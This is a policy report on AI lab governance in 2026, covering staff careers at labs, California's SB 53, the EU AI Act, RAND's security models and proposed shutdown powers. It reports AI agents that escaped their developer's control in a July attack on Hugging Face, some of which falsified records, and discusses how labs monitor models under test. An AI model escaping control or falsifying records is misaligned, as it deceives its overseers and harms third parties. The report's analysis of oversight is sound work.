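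Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who has criticised Anthropic, declined to sign because he found the text too strong. Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, said some organisations agreed in private but feared damage to their relationships or funding. Hendrycks had an incentive to suggest that his support was wider than the list of signatories. But if he is right, a lab can influence the public debate without lobbying, because many safety groups want its money, data or goodwill.

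Anthropic does not appear to have answered the statement directly. In February, when the company dropped its promise to pause, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, had denied that this was a reversal. In October Amodei had answered Calvin's similar criticisms at length, pointing to Anthropic's support for SB 53 and export controls, the delayed release of Mythos and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. thezvi accepted that Anthropic had given up a good deal by making these choices, but thought circumstances had forced several of them.

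A week after the statement, Amodei published another defence, this time in response to rival executives who had suggested he wanted people to hand control to AI. He called that idea "absurd" and conceded that self-improvement might need limits, without saying where to set them, according to Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d’Anthropic se défend de vouloir “céder le libre arbitre humain”* (2026).

### Should people worried about AI take these jobs?

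Coxon and Hubinger held similar views of the danger, but one left and the other stayed. People outside the labs face the same choice when they decide whether to apply.

The argument for applying is that some jobs at a lab are meant to reduce the risk directly. People who work on alignment, security or safety rules have access to the strongest models, a lot of computing power and expert colleagues, most of which outsiders lack. Somebody who drafts a lab's rules can also talk every day to the engineers who have to follow them. If the lab is unusually responsible, it may set an example to rivals, give credible warnings and lobby for good laws. The experience is also useful later, including to a government that needs people who understand labs.

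The main argument against working at an AI lab is that a successful lab speeds up the whole field and leaves everyone less time to make AI safe. Most jobs there, including those in sales and recruitment, contribute to that success. Even safety research can have this effect, because a model that does what customers ask sells better. Sceptics add that a lab is an ordinary profit-seeking company, whatever commitments are in its charter, and that people who try to improve it from inside would achieve more at a regulator.

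A job at a lab can also change the person who takes it. Working with friendly colleagues who worry less about the risks makes it easier to worry less too. Pay that rises with each year of service discourages people from leaving. Later employers who value independence, such as a regulator or a third-party evaluator, may distrust someone who still owns shares in the lab. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it.

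A company normally offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, so an applicant who refuses a harmful job probably leaves it to somebody slightly less effective. This makes it a weak excuse to say, as applicants sometimes do, that somebody else would do the job anyway. The same reasoning gives a strong candidate a reason to accept a job that really does reduce risk.

Whether to accept a job at a lab therefore depends more on the role than on the company. A security engineer who protects model weights has a fairly clear case for accepting, and a researcher hired to make models more capable has a much weaker one. Policy jobs are harder to judge because the same post can involve writing a safety rule one month and opposing a safety bill the next. Before accepting, a candidate could ask who decides the company's position on a bill, whether staff may refuse to argue for a position they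 think dangerous, and what they may say in public if they leave.

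## What can outside rules do that internal rules cannot?

In February 2026, Anthropic was able to drop its promise to pause because nobody outside the company had a say in it. A law stays in force even if the company it governs changes its mind or its management. It can also bind every competitor, force a lab to disclose facts it would rather keep private, and punish violations.

Companies can write rules faster than legislatures can. California took a year after the veto of SB 1047 to enact the narrower SB 53, which took effect three months later, in January 2026. Anthropic revised its policy five times between February and July 2026. Lab staff can also write rules in technical detail that few legislators could match, and they can test a model months before anyone outside the company knows it exists.

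The laws that now apply to labs, or soon will, have the four legal advantages to very different degrees.

### What the laws demand of policy staff

| Law | Main duties | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | State Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
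| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report safety incidents within 72 hours | State Attorney General, with a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| The EU's AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Test models, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | European Commission, with powers to enforce since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

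Illinois's law, SB 315, follows California's approach and adds annual independent audits from 2028. Policy staff will then have to keep evidence that satisfies an auditor as well as their own executives.

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts its heaviest duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. Their frameworks must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally. For the policy team, much of the work is a calendar:

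- review the framework at least once a year, and publish any material change, with the reason for it, within 30 days
- by the launch of each new model, publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders were involved
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets
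- report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury

SB 53 also protects the same staff from retaliation. It covers employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Anthropic's internal channel covers only breaches of its policy, so the law gives an employee who believes a launch is dangerous but within the rules somewhere to take the complaint. The law does not list outside evaluators among those who can receive such reports, so it offers little help in a dispute like the one over the OpenAI employees dismissed in October.

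The EU's code of practice details how a company can meet its duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act still binds Meta. A signatory writes a safety framework, gives the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model, and reports serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers weaken the claim that only a lab can examine its models closely, although the Commission needs enough skilled staff to use them.

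The definition of a reportable incident matters as much as the deadline. If a thief copied a lab's model weights, the EU code would call for a report within five days. California would require one only if the theft led to death, injury or a catastrophe. A policy team that knew only California's rules could wrongly conclude that it had nothing to report in Europe.

### How a promise becomes a duty

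SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, so a company that breaks its own framework breaks the law. Legislators don't have to know how to test a model for hacking ability, because the company describes its method and the state holds it to the description. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, presents this as a way to use the companies' expertise while giving the government power to check their claims.

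Suppose a lab promises to repeat its biological tests every six months. The tests are due on 1 July, but staff don't finish them until 31 July. On 15 July the lab launches a new model and states publicly that it has met every requirement of its framework.

Under a voluntary policy, the staff might record a delay in testing and tell the board. The lab would then decide whether to tell the public. Anthropic did so in 2024, after it finished a round of tests three days late. The lab could also lengthen the interval between tests to a year. Customers might complain, but the policy would not let any outsider penalize the lab.

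Under SB 53, the missed deadline is a failure to comply with the framework, and the Attorney General can sue. The statement of 15 July may be a second violation, unless the lab made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The lab can lengthen future intervals if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days, but the missed deadline remains a violation.

The lab doesn't have to report the missed deadline, though, because a late test is not a critical safety incident. The Attorney General would probably find out only from an employee or someone who compared the lab's published dates.

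The fine is also small. The most the Attorney General could win for both violations is $2 million, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 21 minutes. The European maximum for the same company would be $1.5 billion. In the earlier example of two labs deciding whether to ship, a penalty changed the decision only if it exceeded the gain from shipping early, and a few million dollars will rarely exceed that gain for a major launch. California's law probably has more effect through the threat of a public lawsuit and the legal argument it gives staff who want to delay a launch.

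### The company can write less

SB 53 names the ten subjects but leaves most of the content to the company. A lab must describe how it sets capability thresholds, for example, but no official checks whether those thresholds are low enough. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the law as a lighter touch than SB 1047, with requirements "that companies can fill in as they establish best practices".

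Once a lab can be fined for breaking a promise, a cautious lawyer will prefer vague promises because they are hard to break. A lab can also keep two documents, a detailed one that it calls voluntary and a thinner one for regulators. OpenAI already publishes its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers legal requirements, alongside its Preparedness Framework.

SB 53 gives little protection to a promise that a company wants to withdraw. The law had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic removed its promise to pause. Even if the Responsible Scaling Policy was the document the law covered, the law required Anthropic only to publish the new text and a justification. New managers would still have a legal duty to keep a framework, but they might remove a strict clause from it.

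The law still bars a lab from leaving a required subject out of its framework, replacing the framework without disclosing the change, or making materially misleading claims about its compliance. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring companies to assess and reduce serious risks, whatever their frameworks say. A thin framework could itself be evidence that a lab had not met that duty.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

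The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had broken its framework by releasing the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

OpenAI had treated the model as "High" for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework required safeguards for such models against misalignment, such as deception and sabotage of safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that it needed them only when a model combined high hacking ability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that this model lacked that autonomy.

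OpenAI also called its own wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

The evidence doesn't settle who was right, but OpenAI's defence raises a concern because a lab that explains an unclear rule only at launch can choose the reading that permits the launch. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the text beforehand, which seems fair even if OpenAI had always understood the rule as it claimed.

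Under SB 53, the company no longer has the final say in such a dispute, because a judge can reject its reading. A judge might hold unclear wording against the company that wrote it, or might hesitate to fine anyone under a rule with two reasonable meanings. But only the Attorney General can bring the case. His office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and by December there was apparently no public finding or penalty. The accusation remains unproven, and no court has yet decided how strictly to read a framework.

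### California sues under older laws

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53.

The newer law, SB 53, fits the attack badly. Nobody died, and the known damage was far below the law's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe. The attack would count as a critical safety incident only under a clause covering models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Some of the agents falsified records, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether the clause applies. Unfair competition law is broader and can cover misleading statements to customers. The complaint alleges that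 OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies.

The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct at issue. Both would hurt the company more than a $1 million fine. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab has found, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published.

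The dispute also tests the power to compel disclosure. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is accurate, an official inquiry obtained a number that would be very useful for judging the company's safety claims. But the complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's charge that OpenAI had withheld details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". These are one side's allegations. Still, a subpoena can lead to a court order, which an outside evaluator working under contract usually cannot get.

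Under SB 53, the state can know far more about labs' incidents than a customer choosing between two labs can. The act exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the yearly summary that the Office of Emergency Services will publish from 2027 will omit the companies' names.

Others are using general law too. Four days before Bonta sued, advocacy groups including Public Citizen sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Private groups can't enforce SB 53, but they can sue for unfair competition if they show they lost money or property. The Iowa Attorney General leads 15 states that cited consumer protection and data privacy laws when they demanded answers from OpenAI about the attack.

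These cases pose a risk to labs that prefer light regulation. If no specific rule defines adequate monitoring, a judge may define it after an accident. The judge would give the company less warning than a regulator would, and might have less technical knowledge.

### RAND's four ways to govern security

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), describes four models that a government could use if it wants more than company-written rules for AI. The report is based on a study of seven American schemes for enforcing security in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and on interviews with experts from government, industry and cybersecurity.

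| Model | How it works | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards | Congress makes security rules binding on all high-risk developers; inspectors can fine them or suspend operations | High | High | High |
| Approval for federal use | A developer must meet security rules to sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Companies agree on common rules; outside assessors check them, and a company can lose its certificate | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
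| Assisted self-regulation | Each company chooses its own practices; the government shares intelligence, expertise and testing | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are RAND's judgements, since none of the four schemes existed for AI. They also concern protecting AI systems from theft, misuse and compromise, so they may not apply to a rule about automated research, for example.

The main trade-off is between reaching unwilling companies and getting companies to cooperate. A law can cover a company that objects to it, but strict rules cost more and may keep out small firms. Conditions on federal contracts are easier to impose, but a lab can avoid them by giving up the contracts. Certification may produce better practical rules because company engineers help write them, but the companies also have to agree to join, which lowers the standard. The White House accord has outside auditors but no certificate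 to lose, so it falls between contract conditions and certification.

Mitch and colleagues also found that a scheme works less well when any of four parts is weak: the body in charge, the requirements, the checks and the penalties. SB 53 has a public enforcer, but it lets companies set their own requirements, does not require audits and caps each penalty at $1 million. By this measure it is closer to supervised self-regulation than to RAND's government standards. Illinois's audits would strengthen the checks.

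For RAND, the choice depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is. Strict government standards may be worth the burden if frontier models could cause a catastrophe, while a milder view of the risk favours the lighter approaches. That is reasonable, but the attacks of 2026, which came after the report, make it harder to defend relying on market pressure alone.

### California's proposed shutdown order

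In mid-November, California's government published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommendations written with advice from four outside experts. The recommendations would move the state much closer to RAND's first model. The state would write baseline standards for all developers, and large developers would face independent checks throughout training, development and release, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

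Licensed verification organisations would turn the standards into tests, keep assessing the models, and give the regulator their unredacted findings. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported that the state could revoke the licence of an organisation that lacked independence or skill, and might assign evaluators to labs instead of letting labs hire their own. At a state hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR said auditors felt "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. Having the state assign auditors would remove much of that pressure. The embedded evaluators of 2026 have no comparable protection.

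The proposed shutdown power would apply when strong evidence pointed to an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. An order would take effect immediately, before a court reviewed it, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relayed an Anadolu Agency report, said officials would have to use the least restrictive effective measure and lift the order once the danger had passed. Developers of large systems would also have to show in advance that they could shut a model down.

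A state shutdown order would probably not have stopped the July attack, because OpenAI didn't link the attack to its agents until a week after it ended. The report also recommends cutting the deadline for critical incident reports from 15 days to 48 hours, but OpenAI announced its role the day after making the link, so the shorter deadline would have made no difference either. An independent monitor inside the company might have helped more, if someone had shown it the message board in May or the alert in June. A shutdown order is better suited to a known danger that a company refuses to act on.

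The report also calls for a power to cap recursive self-improvement, and for labs to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research. A cap would need a definition of automated research that a court could apply, but Anthropic rewrote its own definition twice in 2026.

All of this needs legislation, and at the start of December it was still a list of recommendations. California's legislators were due back on the 7th, when they could introduce bills. Newsom was about to hand over to Xavier Becerra, so any bill will probably depend on a governor who did not commission the report. Legislators can build on two recently signed laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Newsom has ordered agencies to speed up work on both.

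### Amodei's compulsory wait

The law that Amodei outlined in November could extend Anthropic's 14-day wait to every lab and require 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help build its successor. No company can impose such a rule on the others. A compulsory wait delays each lab, but it should weaken a lab's competitive position much less than a voluntary wait would. It also avoids most of the antitrust problems of a private agreement between labs.

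To enforce the wait, which was still a proposal in early December, regulators would have to monitor work inside the labs. They would need to know when training ended, which models advanced the frontier, and whether a given experiment was safety research or a step towards the next model. Anthropic can answer those questions by asking its own staff. A government would need definitions, access and inspectors, and could easily overlook a lab with no visible new product. A foreign lab outside the law's reach would not have to wait, which is why Amodei also wants coordination between governments.

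Amodei's proposal and California's would work well together. How well a cap or a waiting period works depends on the quality of the information it is based on, which the independent monitors in California's proposal could supply.

### Is it too early for detailed rules?

Opponents of stricter law argue that nobody knows enough yet. *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, favours disclosure over technical rules because the field has no agreed standards for dangerous behaviour. Anthropic's experience supports this view. It had to abandon fixed numbers in its own policy after a year, and a legislature would have taken longer to remove them.

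Singer and colleagues accept the problem but point out that waiting for evidence leaves society exposed. On this view, SB 53 is a way to gather evidence for later laws. The Carnegie report draws on inside knowledge, but two people who worked on it, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Dean Ball, have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is not an outside view of the industry.

The objection applies most strongly to rules that write a specific test or number into law, and less to duties that don't depend on a mature science, such as switching on monitoring, keeping records that nobody can alter, or telling a victim about a break-in. Johnson noted METR's testimony to Congress that many labs mainly use other AI systems to monitor models under test, or rely on instructions in the prompt to restrain them. A law could require a second, independent barrier without specifying a product.

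Another worry is regulatory capture, where companies shape the rules to serve their own interests. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. Fortune (2026) cited an expert who thought this might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors.

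The amendment may both address a real gap and serve OpenAI's interests. OpenAI's July escape, which harmed Hugging Face, had just exposed the gap, and a company that already has such monitoring loses little when rivals must buy it. Whatever OpenAI's motives, legislators can judge the amendment by whether it would have caught that escape and how much it would cost a smaller lab.

SB 53 mostly spares small firms. Only companies with more than $500 million in revenue have to publish a framework. Smaller developers of frontier-scale models have to publish basic facts about each model and report critical incidents, but the law's civil penalties apply only to the large companies. This leaves a gap, because a well-funded start-up could train a very dangerous model before it has many customers. The legislature acknowledged that smaller companies might need further rules later. A threshold based on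 what a model can do would close the gap, but a company might not know whether it was covered until it had trained the model.

The last objection is that each state will write a different law. From January, a lab will have to report some incidents to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days, under separate definitions, and Europe has its own deadlines. A policy team can work to the shortest deadline and the broadest definition, though this burdens a small legal department more than a large one. President Trump has issued an executive order discouraging state rules. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, replied that his law would make a good national standard (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026).

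SB 53 already allows for part of that. If a federal rule on incident reports is at least as strict, California can let companies follow it instead. The same approach could cover frameworks and audits. If Congress overrode the states with a weaker law, labs would have a single set of rules, but California's Attorney General could lose the power to hold them to their own frameworks.
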